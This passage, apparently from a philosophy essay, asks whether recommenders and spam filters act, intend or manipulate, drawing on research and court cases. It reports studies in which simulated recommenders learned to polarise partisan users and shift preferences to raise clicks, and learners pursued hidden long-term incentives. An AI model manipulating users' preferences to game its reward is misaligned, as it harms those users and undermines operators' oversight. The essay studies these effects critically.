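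Only the recommender with a model can change without retraining, and something has to update the model first. A recommender built on a language model might also change at once if an engineer described the new facts in its prompt, but she would have to test this because the description might have no effect.

A recommender can adapt to its influence on people even when its reward seems to exclude that influence. One proposal for preventing recommenders from changing people's opinions is to reward them for the clicks predicted by a model of each person's original opinions, instead of for real clicks. Kenton and colleagues point out that engineers usually fit such models to records of what people did after seeing recommendations. If the recommendations had changed people differently, the records would differ, and so would the predictions and the policy trained on them.

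The method's proof applies only when every agent makes the best available choice in every situation, which real recommenders do not. The method's result also depends on which variables the modeller includes. If a system aims at return visits and the modeller leaves them out, the method may label watch time as the goal because watch time leads to return visits.

### Which effects were the reason

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to identify which effects an agent intends. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been certain to bring about the same outcome. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob would no longer want to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, so he intended to get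 the money. He would still want to start it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

The same reasoning applies to the recommender that ranks the quieter video, at 1.41, above the clip, at 1.18. If the clip were certain to leave people equally keen to return, its value would be 1.81, and the system would choose it instead. Tomorrow's visit was therefore part of the reason for showing the quieter video. Suppose the quieter video also teaches people about gardening. If the clip were certain to teach them as much, its value would still be 1.18, so the gardening lesson is a side effect.

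The spam filter does not compare the effects of putting a message in the inbox with the effects of putting it in the junk folder. Even if the prize message were certain to do no harm in the inbox, the filter would still score it 0.952 and send it to junk.

Ward and colleagues also describe a recommender that has data on whether a viewer prefers comedy or drama. It can show her what she likes or something addictive, and she will watch either. Both policies earn the maximum reward, so we can't tell from watch time alone which one the system has learned. But if addictive content did not tempt her, only matching her taste would still get her to watch.

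A recommender could pass this test without meeting Davidson's standard. Ward and colleagues distinguish the intention with which an agent acts from intentional mental states, and they want a definition that researchers can test by observing behaviour. Their behavioural definition matches the one based on the agent's own beliefs only if the agent would still choose well after its circumstances changed. A frozen recommender may not, so an engineer applying the behavioural test must again decide whether retraining counts.

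### A short-sighted learner inside a longer loop

Engineers might try to stop a recommender from seeking long-term effects by training it on immediate reward alone. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike found that this can fail in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). They were concerned that a system can get better at predicting clicks by making its users more predictable. They call an incentive to change users hidden if the learner would not pursue it even with unlimited training. Changing the training method may reveal the incentive, even if the reward stays the same.

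They tested this with a game in which a learner plays against its past self. In each round it can cooperate or defect, and cooperating lowers its score by half a point in that round but raises it by a full point in the next. A learner that always cooperates averages zero points a round, and one that always defects averages minus half a point. With γ at zero, the learner counts only the present round and so should always defect.

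Learners trained in the ordinary way almost never cooperated. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. At intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth and randomly varies settings such as how fast they learn. Learners in large populations then often cooperated, although γ was still zero, because those that happened to cooperate scored better and the outer loop copied them. Larger populations and more frequent selection made cooperation more common.

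Learners cooperated even when the outer loop acted after every round, so selection over longer periods can't be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the last round, and so tends to have a higher reward now. A similar correlation affected Q-learning with no outer loop. In three of five runs with the discount factor γ set to zero, the learner kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. Setting γ to zero therefore doesn't guarantee that a learner will behave as if only the present mattered.

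The researchers also built a simulated news recommender, a small network that learned to predict which type of article a user would click. Whenever it put a topic at the top of a user's page, users of that type became more interested in the topic. Users who liked what they saw also came back more often, and others less often. The team ran the recommender 20 times with population-based training and 20 times without it. Population-based training made predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further, and changed the mix of users faster.

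More accurate recommenders might change their users more for some other reason, so Krueger and colleagues also compared systems with the same accuracy. Systems with the outer loop caused less change than ordinary ones below about 60% accuracy, and more above it. This fits the idea that only fairly capable learners can exploit the incentive, though the researchers had built the two kinds of influence into the environment.

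They also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that each learner's investments benefit the next learner to arrive. This reduced cooperation in the simple game to nearly the ordinary level in most conditions, but it did not work well in the news environment.

### Recommenders that change simulated viewers

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, define a test specifically for influence on opinions. A recommender exploits "user tampering" if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations did not affect preferences. Whether such influence is manipulation is a separate question. Because the definition compares the results of two training runs, a recommender that has stopped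 learning can still meet it.

In their simulation, a Q-learning recommender made 30 recommendations in a row to one person, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time. It trained on five kinds of user, including a "strong left" user who began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on either a centrist or a right-wing one. Whenever a partisan user saw an article from the opposite side, she became more likely to click on articles from her own.

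Showing this user a right-wing article initially lowers expected clicks by 0.3, from 0.4 to 0.1. But if 15 left-wing recommendations will follow, it increases total expected clicks as long as it raises her chance of clicking on each of them by more than two percentage points.

The recommender learned to exploit this. It spent roughly the first quarter of the sequence identifying which side a user was on. It then showed partisans mostly articles from the opposite side during the second quarter, and mostly articles from their own side during the second half. The centrist's preferences didn't respond in this way, and the recommender mostly showed him centrist articles. The same three phases appeared with partisan users it had not encountered in training. The difference between partisans and centrists is good evidence that the influence on users' preferences was a reason for the recommendations,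 because without it there would be nothing to gain from showing partisans articles they rarely click on.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude rule that recommended sources at random for the first ten steps and then stuck with whichever had got the most clicks. It got a similar total number of clicks, so the recommender could have done nearly as well without polarising people deliberately. Repeated training runs nevertheless led to the same strategy. They used a simple form of Q-learning that will find the best policy given enough training. The deep learning systems on real platforms have no such guarantee, so they might miss a strategy of this kind even where it would get more clicks.

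In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues compared a short-sighted recommender with one trained by reinforcement learning. The simulated viewers' preferences could move around a circle. Viewers' choices were more predictable in some parts of the circle, which made it easier to earn engagement there. All the viewers started with similar preferences, which drifted towards whatever they expected to find convenient given what the recommender showed them.

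The researchers scored the items that viewers chose against three sets of preferences: the viewers' preferences at the time, their original preferences, and the preferences they would have developed with a random recommender. They then trained a third system to do well on all three scores.

| Preferences used for scoring | Short-sighted | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning on all three scores |
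|---|---|---|---|
| At the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Original | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| With a random recommender | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning produced the most engagement, but its recommendations had slightly negative value by the viewers' original standards. It had moved most viewers into one small region of the circle. The short-sighted recommender moved them the same way, though less, so a change in viewers' preferences is not enough to show that a recommender chose its outputs to cause that change.

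A real platform can't look up anyone's preferences, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from records of what viewers saw and chose. The model ranked the recommenders correctly but made ordinary reinforcement learning look safer than it was, estimating its total over the three scores at 8.91 when the true total was 6.33. The researchers say they designed the simulation so that a reinforcement learner would act on its incentive, and that a learner in a real setting might not.

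### Tests on real platforms

In 2019 Minmin Chen and colleagues reported live tests on YouTube of a recommender trained with REINFORCE, a method that makes an output more likely if high reward followed it. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, reports that the tests changed watch time by less than 1%, and that each stage of the system became the control for the next. Even a small percentage of YouTube's watch time is a lot of viewing. But a gain in watch time doesn't show whether the recommender changed what people wanted or got better at finding what they already wanted.

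Platforms and researchers have kept working on longer-term objectives. In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction*, Matveev, Makeev and colleagues (2026) trained a retrieval system to increase the total reward over a session. They compared it with supervised systems through off-policy estimation, which uses records from an old recommender to estimate how a new one would have performed.

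The basic idea is to reweight the records. Suppose that, on a certain kind of visit, the old system showed a video 10% of the time and the new one would show it 30% of the time. Each recorded response to that video then counts three times. If two recommendations in a row each have this ratio, the pair counts nine times, and a run of five counts 243 times. A few unusual histories can therefore dominate an estimate of long-term effects. A system trained on session totals also can't learn about effects that appear only after the session ends, such as a change in what someone wants to watch next month.

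*LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (2026) gives a clearer example of a trade-off between immediate and total reward. In the KuaiRec test environment, its system earned about 0.64 per recommendation and kept simulated users for 16.4 steps, for a total of 10.5. Another reinforcement learning method earned 0.80 per recommendation, but its users left after 11.0 steps, for a total of 8.8. This suggests the system gave up some immediate reward to keep users longer. However, the users were simulated, and Rawat warns that reinforcement learning's successes depend on accurate simulators.

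Long-term aims can also enter a deployed system through its training labels and the measures used in live trials. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) presents EASQ, which trains a short-video recommender on users' answers to satisfaction questionnaires. In a seven-day live trial, users who got the new system spent more time on the app and reported more satisfaction.

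A few months later, *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026), whose method corrects for bias in satisfaction labels, used an EASQ model as the control in one of its trials. Two pairs of systems ran for seven days, each pair with 5% of the main feed's traffic, and the new versions did better on every measure, including one of "long-term retention". As in YouTube's tests, a later system was compared with an earlier improvement. None of this shows that the recommenders learned to change people's preferences, and a seven-day trial would miss most slow changes.

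### A ranker that survives its trials

Suppose engineers train two rankers to predict clicks, with slightly different settings. In a trial, 60% of people given the first ranker are still using the app three months later, compared with 62% of those given the second. The engineers keep the second ranker because of its effect on whether people keep using the app, even though it was trained only to predict clicks.

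In one sense the engineers have selected the ranker for its effects. The philosopher Elliott Sober distinguishes selecting things for a property from selecting things that happen to have it. He describes a toy that lets only the smallest balls fall through. If the smallest balls are all green, the toy selects green balls, but it selects them for being small. The second ranker might bring people back because it finds better videos or because it makes them afraid of missing something. Either way, the engineers selected it for bringing people back. They may not know which method it uses, and they might reject the ranker if they did.

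This gives the ranker a function, in the sense that a heart has one, but it's less clear that it gives the ranker a goal. If the ranker puts a cooking lesson at the top of someone's page, it does so because it predicts that she will click. The trial explains why the platform uses this ranker, but not why the ranker chose the lesson over another video for her. If cooking lessons stopped bringing people back but still got clicks, the ranker would keep recommending them, even after retraining on new clicks. Only another trial would lead the engineers to replace it.

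The trial also provides much less information than ordinary training. Choosing between two rankers settles one yes-or-no question, and ten such choices can pick out at most one candidate from 1,024. That might be enough to adjust a few weights in a scoring formula, but not to work out what to show millions of people in different situations. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender had to learn a multi-stage strategy that depended on the user. A trial could favour a ranker that already had such a strategy, but repeated trials could usually build one only if each partial version did better than the last, as in biological evolution.

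Krueger and colleagues' results are the best reason not to dismiss this possibility. Their outer loop also selected whole learners by results, and it produced behaviour that served later rewards even though γ was zero. But their learners had only a very simple strategy to find, and the loop copied the winners' learned parameters directly. A platform that automatically tested thousands of rankings and copied the winners would be much closer to their setup than one whose engineers try a new design every few months, though there is no obvious point at which one kind of selection becomes the other.

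By Kenton and colleagues' test, the ranker alone does not adapt to its long-term effects, but the system made up of the ranker, its training and the trials does. Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar division in reinforcement learning, where a "critic" is trained only to estimate the reward for each possible output accurately, and an "actor" is trained only to choose outputs the critic rates highly. An analyst who treated the critic as the only agent could wrongly conclude that the system was not trying to influence the world. Similarly, the ranker's short-sighted training does not show that the platform's whole system has no long-term goal.

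The test doesn't settle who in that system has the goal, because Kenton and colleagues' method can't separate two decision-makers who share an objective and treats all their decisions as one agent's. The better reason for attributing the goal to the engineers alone is that they can pursue return visits in other ways. If the trials stopped working, they could interview people who had left or redesign the app, while the ranker could only keep predicting clicks.

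Replacing the engineers with a script that automatically keeps each winner would not make the ranker any more capable of this. The script and the ranker together would adapt to long-term effects without anyone approving each change. That would strengthen the case for saying that the combined system had a goal, but it would give no new reason to say that the ranker had one by itself.

### What platform data could settle

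Simulations can't show how strongly recommendations change real people, because their designers choose the strength of the effect. Kasirzadeh and Evans decided how much an opposing article polarises someone, and Krueger and colleagues decided that people become more interested in whatever topic they see at the top. Simulations with three news sources also can't show whether a learner would find a strategy that increases its reward among millions of videos, when people's behaviour also changes for many reasons unrelated to the recommender.

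More realistic simulated users would help only partly. *Exploring Recommender System Evaluation* (2026) says that live trials are slow and expensive and can give people a worse experience, but that existing simulated users based on language models fail to reproduce how people perceive and use a platform. Its own simulated users can look at images, move between pages and get tired. But checking that they get tired of the same things as real people still requires data from real people.

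A platform could measure its influence more directly by randomly assigning new users to different recommenders for several months, then showing all of them the same selection of videos. If the groups then chose differently, the recommenders had probably changed what users wanted. Comparing the groups while they still had different recommenders would not show this, because people can only choose from what is on the page.

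To find out whether the influence was also a reason for the recommendations, the platform would need to compare training methods. Engineers could train two copies of a recommender on the same records, but shuffle the later rewards for one copy so that they no longer depended on what each person had seen. If the two copies made the same recommendations, later effects probably did not shape them. If the recommendations differed, the engineers would still have to find out which effects mattered. For example, a recommender might show someone the first episode of a series because she will come back for the second, without changing her tastes.

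The most useful evidence about rankers that survive trials would be a record of every candidate, what the trial measured and why the engineers kept the winner. Published code does not normally include this. A platform could also borrow the idea behind context swapping and regularly move people between rankers during a trial. If a ranker wins when it keeps the same viewers throughout but loses its advantage when its viewers are moved to other rankers, its success would seem to depend on changes that build up in its viewers over time. The platform could then try to identify those changes.

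## Whose action the output is

Suppose the ranker that won its trial brings people back by making them afraid of missing something. A viewer who reads about this in the news will probably blame the company. Her reaction fits a simple answer to Tollon's question, which is that the output is the operator's action. On this answer, the company did something to her and used the ranker to do it.

### Designers, users and their tools

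The philosopher Deborah Johnson defends a version of this answer in *Computer systems* (2006). She takes from the standard theory five conditions for an action that we can judge morally: (1) the agent has an internal state of beliefs, desires and an "intending to act"; (2) the agent's body does something; (3) the internal state causes this behavior; (4) the behavior has an effect; and (5) the effect falls on someone whom it can help or harm.

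Johnson grants that computers meet the last four conditions. A spam filter's calculations cause a message to move, which can harm an applicant. The filter fails the first condition because it has no mental states, and above all no intending to act. In her example, John and Jack have the same beliefs and desires about Mary, and each has a gun at hand. Only John shoots, because only he forms an intending to act, which Johnson traces to his freedom.

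The appeal to freedom is the weakest part of the argument. Johnson admits that human freedom is somewhat mysterious, and she says we have no way of knowing whether a computer's unpredictability is like ours. But then we can't rule out that the two are alike, so her conclusion that computers can never be moral agents is too strong.

Johnson's positive account doesn't depend on freedom. When someone types a few words into a search engine, the results depend on those words and on how the designers set the system up to respond, although nobody chose that particular list. Johnson says the system has "intentionality" in this limited sense, which rust lacks. On her account, the system is part of the action but not an actor by itself. The designer, the system and the user each contribute to what happens, and she thinks we should judge all three.

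This fits Microsoft's mail service well. If an administrator set it to delete spam silently and it deletes a job offer, the engineers may be responsible for the bad score, but the administrator is responsible for making the loss permanent.

However, an output can be both the operator's doing and the system's. People breed sheepdogs for herding, train them and send them to particular fields, but the dogs still do the herding. Johnson's account shows that people are always involved in what a filter does. To show that only people act, she has to rely on the claim that the filter has no intentions, and a supporter of Butlin or Burge would reply that acting doesn't require intentions.

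### Outputs that nobody foresaw

Nobody at the mail company decided to hide the job offer. Johnson discusses a much worse case, in which a landmine kills a child years after a battle. Neither the designers nor the soldiers meant to kill her, but their intentions explain why the mine was there and why it exploded when she stepped on it. Johnson therefore denies that the mine acted independently.

Johnson then considers a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers and infects them with a worm. It learns from each attempt, so after a while its designer and user can't know exactly how it works. She thinks this makes no difference, because people programmed how it learns. The designer and user are responsible for the risk they took by releasing something whose effects they could not foresee.

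Davidson's example of a man who flips a light switch and unknowingly alerts a prowler supports her view. The operator likewise turned on the filter intentionally and, by doing so, unintentionally hid a job offer.

But on Davidson's theory, the output is an effect of the operator's action, not an action itself. Suppose the operator turned on the filter in January and the offer went to junk in March. Davidson thinks we can describe an action by its later effects, but this doesn't make those effects part of the action. If a man plants a bomb on Monday and it explodes on Friday, he finished acting on Monday. Likewise, the operator's action was turning on the filter in January. Strictly speaking, the output was nobody's action, just as the flight of a bullet isn't an action even though the gunman acted. "The output is the operator's action" is best understood as shorthand for "the operator did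 something that we can describe by its output".

It is harder to say how far such descriptions reach. People who reported messages containing "prize" as spam also helped send the offer to junk, and so did the people who made the processor. If every distant effect counted as a person's action, thousands of strangers would have hidden the offer.

When we trace an outcome back to someone's action, we commonly stop at the first free decision we reach. If I lend my neighbour a ladder and he unexpectedly uses it to burgle a house, the burglary is his action. By this rule, what a filter does is not the action of the people whose reports trained it, because the operator freely decided to use those reports. If a spammer deliberately floods the filter with misleading mail, some of its mistakes might not be the operator's action either. It could also matter whether the filter is an agent, because if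 it made free decisions of its own, someone could argue that we should stop at the filter, before we reach the operator.

### People and software as one agent

The action might instead belong to a group that includes both people and software. Enactivists, among whom philosophers usually count Barandiaran and colleagues, explain agency by how a system sustains itself by interacting with its surroundings. *Toward an Enactivist Account of What Constitutes Collective Action* (2025) starts from a problem for both enactivism and theories of group agency, which hold that smaller agents make up a larger one and so have to explain how. The paper concludes that natural and artificial processes can help constitute groups we normally think of as human, and that recommendation algorithms do so for certain groups.

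Suppose a few thousand people who restore old bicycles have never met, but a recommender shows them one another's videos. They argue in the comments and eventually raise enough money to save a factory that makes spare parts. They have no membership list or meeting place, and the group would break up if the recommender stopped matching them. It is at least reasonable to say that the recommender was part of what saved the factory.

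But a part of an agent isn't necessarily an agent. A bacterium's membrane helps make the bacterium an individual, but the membrane itself doesn't swim. If the bicycle group acted, placing a video at the top of a member's page may have been part of that action, like a nerve signal in someone who waves. The same placement also served the platform, which wanted people to keep watching. So even if the enactivist account is right, an output might belong to two larger agents with different goals, and we would still need another argument to show that the recommender itself acted.

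The usual accounts of acting together make it hard to count software as a participant. Butterfill and Sinigaglia (2022), in *Towards a Mechanistically Neutral Account of Acting Jointly*, ask what distinguishes people who cook together from people who cook side by side. They report a broad consensus, after four decades of work, that the answer lies in states of the participants. A spam filter without intentions cannot share any. Their own account relies instead on a collective goal and aims to be neutral about the mechanism behind it. That might make room for unusual participants, but the account is still about how agents act jointly, so it can't be used to show that a filter is an agent.

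A more modest claim is that software changes what people do without acting jointly with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* cites Peter-Paul Verbeek's description of such technologies as "active mediators" and applies it to search engines, which influence what people see by ranking results. Mbioh (2025) argues that the recommenders on YouTube and TikTok blur the boundary between a user's agency and the platform's influence. This seems right about a viewer who has spent years on a page fitted to her past choices. But she and the operator still differ in their power to change the output, since she can skip a video while the operator can rewrite the scoring formula for everyone.

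### Can a recommender manipulate anyone?

Manipulation is a useful test because "manipulate" sounds like something only an agent can do. The ranker that plays on people's fear of missing something might do so before its engineers know about it.

On some accounts, a manipulator must intend to influence the other person in an objectionable way. The engineers had no such intention, and by Davidson's standard the ranker has no intentions, so on these accounts nobody manipulated the viewer. If the engineers discover the method and keep the ranker because of it, they start to manipulate her, even though her page stays the same.

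A recommender trained by reinforcement learning is a less clear case. The one in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation learned to polarise partisan users because this led to more clicks. By a behavioural test of intention, such as Ward and colleagues', it may well have intended to polarise them. Someone who thinks intentions require beliefs and desires would deny this, so the disagreement about whether recommenders manipulate people is partly the same as the disagreement about whether they act.

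Michael Klenk avoids this dispute by dropping the requirement of intent. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, his test is whether the aim of revealing reasons to someone explains how the manipulator chose to influence her. If a man shares news stories to show which group he belongs to, the aim of revealing reasons doesn't explain his choice of stories. Klenk used to call this feature carelessness, but he now calls it indifference because the old word made people think of lazy manipulators, and many manipulators plan very carefully. Another post in his series, Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, says that the influence must be non-accidental but need not be intentional, which allows a single account to cover individuals, groups and recommender systems.

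On this account, the viewer was right to complain from the start. The ranker put a video first because it predicted a click, not because of any good reasons the video might have given her to come back tomorrow. The ranker's influence wasn't accidental either, since the engineers kept it because it brought people back.

The account seems to cover too much. A spam filter influences which messages people read, and it sorts them based on word counts, not on what would reveal reasons to the recipient. Yet calling every spam filter manipulative would be strange. Klenk's defenders could reply that people build filters to help recipients find the mail they have reason to read, so the right aim does explain the design. For a similar reason, a recommender trained on what viewers later say was worth watching might not count as manipulative, while one trained only on clicks would. This is a good reply,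 but it makes whether a system is manipulative depend on what its operator was trying to do.

Even if a recommender can manipulate people without intent, that would not show that it acts. Some orchids attract male wasps by looking and smelling like female wasps. This effect is not accidental, because natural selection favoured it, and it does not work by revealing reasons to the wasp. If we call this manipulation, we are using the word for something that does not require an agent.

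### The dispute over Gmail

American politicians and courts have argued about whose action a spam filter's output is. The dispute grew out of a 2022 study by Iqbal, Khan and colleagues, *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms*. They created 102 email accounts, split equally among Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo, and signed them up for mail from 2 presidential, 78 Senate and 156 House candidates. They collected 318,108 emails between July and November 2020.

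In accounts that the researchers left alone, Gmail marked 67.6% of Republican candidates' emails as spam, compared with 8.2% of Democratic ones. The other two services marked Democratic emails as spam more often, Outlook by 95.8% to 75.4% and Yahoo by a margin of 14.2 percentage points.

The parties might have written different kinds of email, so the researchers compared emails with similar features, such as length, capital letters and number of links, or with similar use of words on particular topics. Gmail's gap remained above 40 points in every comparison. But the researchers did not match emails by how often recipients had complained about the sender, and differences in complaints could explain much of the remaining gap.

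Gmail's filter also responded strongly to its users. In some accounts the researchers repeatedly moved everything from the inbox to the spam folder, and in others they did the reverse. The table shows the results after five rounds.

| What the researchers did in Gmail | Democratic emails marked as spam | Republican emails marked as spam |
|---|---|---|
| Left everything alone | 8.2% | 67.6% |
| Moved inbox mail to spam | 54.2% | 83.9% |
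| Moved spam to the inbox | 0% | 5.34% |

Merely reading the emails made almost no difference. Iqbal and colleagues had no reason to believe that the companies had created the biases deliberately. They suggest that the filters may have learned from voters who reported campaign emails as spam, and then applied what they learned to other people's mail. If so, voters tidying their own inboxes and Google trying to catch spam together hid a lot of Republican email from people who had signed up for it, without either intending to.

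The Republican National Committee complained to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) that the filtering was an illegal contribution to Joe Biden's campaign. According to the FEC's *MUR #7991*, the commissioners voted 6–0 that there was no reason to believe this. KION, a California news outlet, quotes the commission's explanation that a contribution must be made "for the purpose of influencing an election for federal office". According to the FEC's *First General Counsel's Report*, Google credibly said that it applied the filter neutrally and for a commercial purpose.

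The commission was in effect asking Google, not the filter, Anscombe's "Why?" The answer does not rule out that Google disadvantaged Republicans unintentionally, because the rule about contributions concerns only what a company does on purpose.

The RNC also sued, alleging that Google had diverted its emails to spam for a short period each month from February to September 2022. On 16 January 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of the suit. *Republican National Committee v. Google Inc* (2026) describes the alleged filtering as "a service that Google provides to its users", and the RNC was not a Gmail user. The judges thought that some harm to the RNC was arguably foreseeable, but they refused to impose on Google a duty of care towards senders, partly because it might discourage useful filtering. The decision does not set a precedent.

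Goldman (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC's Lawsuit Over Gmail's Spam Filter*, objects to the whole complaint, arguing that every spam filter is biased because filtering means treating some messages worse than others. He thinks Republican emails may have gone to junk more often because they resembled spam. Both sides still treated the filtering as something Google did. Mike Masnick, the editor of the news site Techdirt, criticised the Federal Trade Commission's 2025 letter to Google about the issue as political posturing. In remarks quoted by Krebs on Security (2025), he treats the matter as one of private companies' "editorial decisions".

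Google has since changed which emails its filter can stop. In *Gmail verification program lets political campaigns escape its spam filter*, Campbell (August 2026) reported on a scheme for exempting verified campaigns. This shows how much control the operator has, because an exemption overrides anything the filter has learned about a sender's emails. But the filter may still act in other cases, just as a sheepdog kept out of one field can still herd sheep in the next.

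### Recommendations in court

For recommenders, the main legal question in the United States has been whether Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects the platform. The law bars courts from treating a website as the publisher of information that somebody else provided.

In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a mother sued after her ten-year-old daughter died attempting a "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves until they faint. TikTok had recommended a video of the challenge on the girl's "For You" page. The Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech, so Section 230 did not block claims based on it. The judges indicated that the answer might have been different if the girl had searched for the video. They let the case continue without deciding whether TikTok was to blame for her death.

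The Fourth Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in *M.P. v. Meta Platforms* (2025). The daughter of a man killed in the 2015 Charleston church shooting argued that Facebook's algorithm helped radicalise the gunman. The court held that arranging and ranking other people's posts is part of publishing them, and that Section 230 therefore barred her claims.

The two courts disagreed about liability, but both attributed the ranking to the company. One treated it as the company's own speech, and the other as the company's way of publishing other people's speech. Neither court had to decide whether the algorithm had acted. A defendant must be able to pay damages and obey court orders, and a ranking program can't do either.

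The law also regularly holds one party liable for what another has done. If a delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist while working, the cyclist can often sue the driver's employer, and nobody infers that the driver didn't act. A ruling that TikTok is liable for a recommendation would therefore leave open whether the recommender acted too. Google's victory means that the RNC had no valid legal claim over what Google allegedly did, not that Google did nothing to the RNC's emails.

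### Would an agent take the blame?

Johnson thinks it is dangerous to call computers moral agents, because this separates what they do from the people who make and use them. People may come to believe that technology develops by a logic of its own and stop trying to influence its design. Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, add that companies have something to gain, because if the public accepts that a model is an agent, some of the blame for its outputs may move from the company to an opaque neural network. It is easier to tell the applicant that the filter made a mistake than to tell her that the company accepted a risk of losing her mail when it set the threshold at 0.9.

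This is an argument about how people would react, and it could be right even if the filter were an agent. A more principled argument comes from the ladder example, where we excuse the person who lent the ladder because the burglar made his own decision. If a recommender decided for itself how to keep people watching, its operator might claim the same excuse.

But one person's responsibility need not reduce another's. Two people who plan and carry out a robbery together can each be fully responsible for it. *Computers as Surrogate Agents*, a paper by Johnson and Thomas Powers, compares computers with people who act on behalf of clients, and asks whether acting for a client absolves the person who does it. Whatever the answer, a client who tells his lawyer to hide a document is still responsible for hiding it. An operator that sets a recommender's objective and profits from the results is more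 like this client than like someone who lends a neighbour a ladder.

Another question is whether the system could share the blame. In *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, Courtenage (2023) considers whether machines can be responsible if companies can, since neither is human. He argues that machines may choose their actions but still have an excuse, because their designers determined the beliefs and desires behind those choices.

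Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, gives a more precise argument about systems trained by reinforcement learning. A system whose reward function gives more reward for cheese than for grapes might choose grapes by accident, or because it doesn't know where the cheese is. But if it knows what its outputs lead to and makes no mistakes, it will always choose cheese. It can't learn to prefer grapes either, because its learning is measured against the reward function. If the function rewards something bad, Sripada thinks we can't truly hold the system responsible for pursuing it. Adding randomness only makes the system less predictable, and letting it choose its own reward function raises the same problem about whatever standard it uses to choose.

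If Sripada is right, a recommender could act without being responsible, so calling it an agent would not give us anyone new to blame. But his argument may also rule out blaming the operator's engineers. He points out that people may learn in the same way, and if they do, they can't be truly responsible either. To excuse the recommender but not its engineers on these grounds, we would need evidence that people can revise their basic aims in a way the recommender can't.

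The remaining worry is that nobody will answer for outputs that no one foresaw. An operator may say that it could not have predicted what its recommender would learn, and the recommender can't answer for anything. Johnson's point about risk best answers this worry. The operator may not have foreseen the particular strategy, but it knew it was releasing a system whose strategies it could not fully predict.

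Treating the system as an agent could even strengthen this response. A dog's owner has to take more care if the dog can find its way around fences. Likewise, engineers who know that a recommender can find new ways to keep people watching have more reason to test it before release, monitor it afterwards and keep a way to turn it off.
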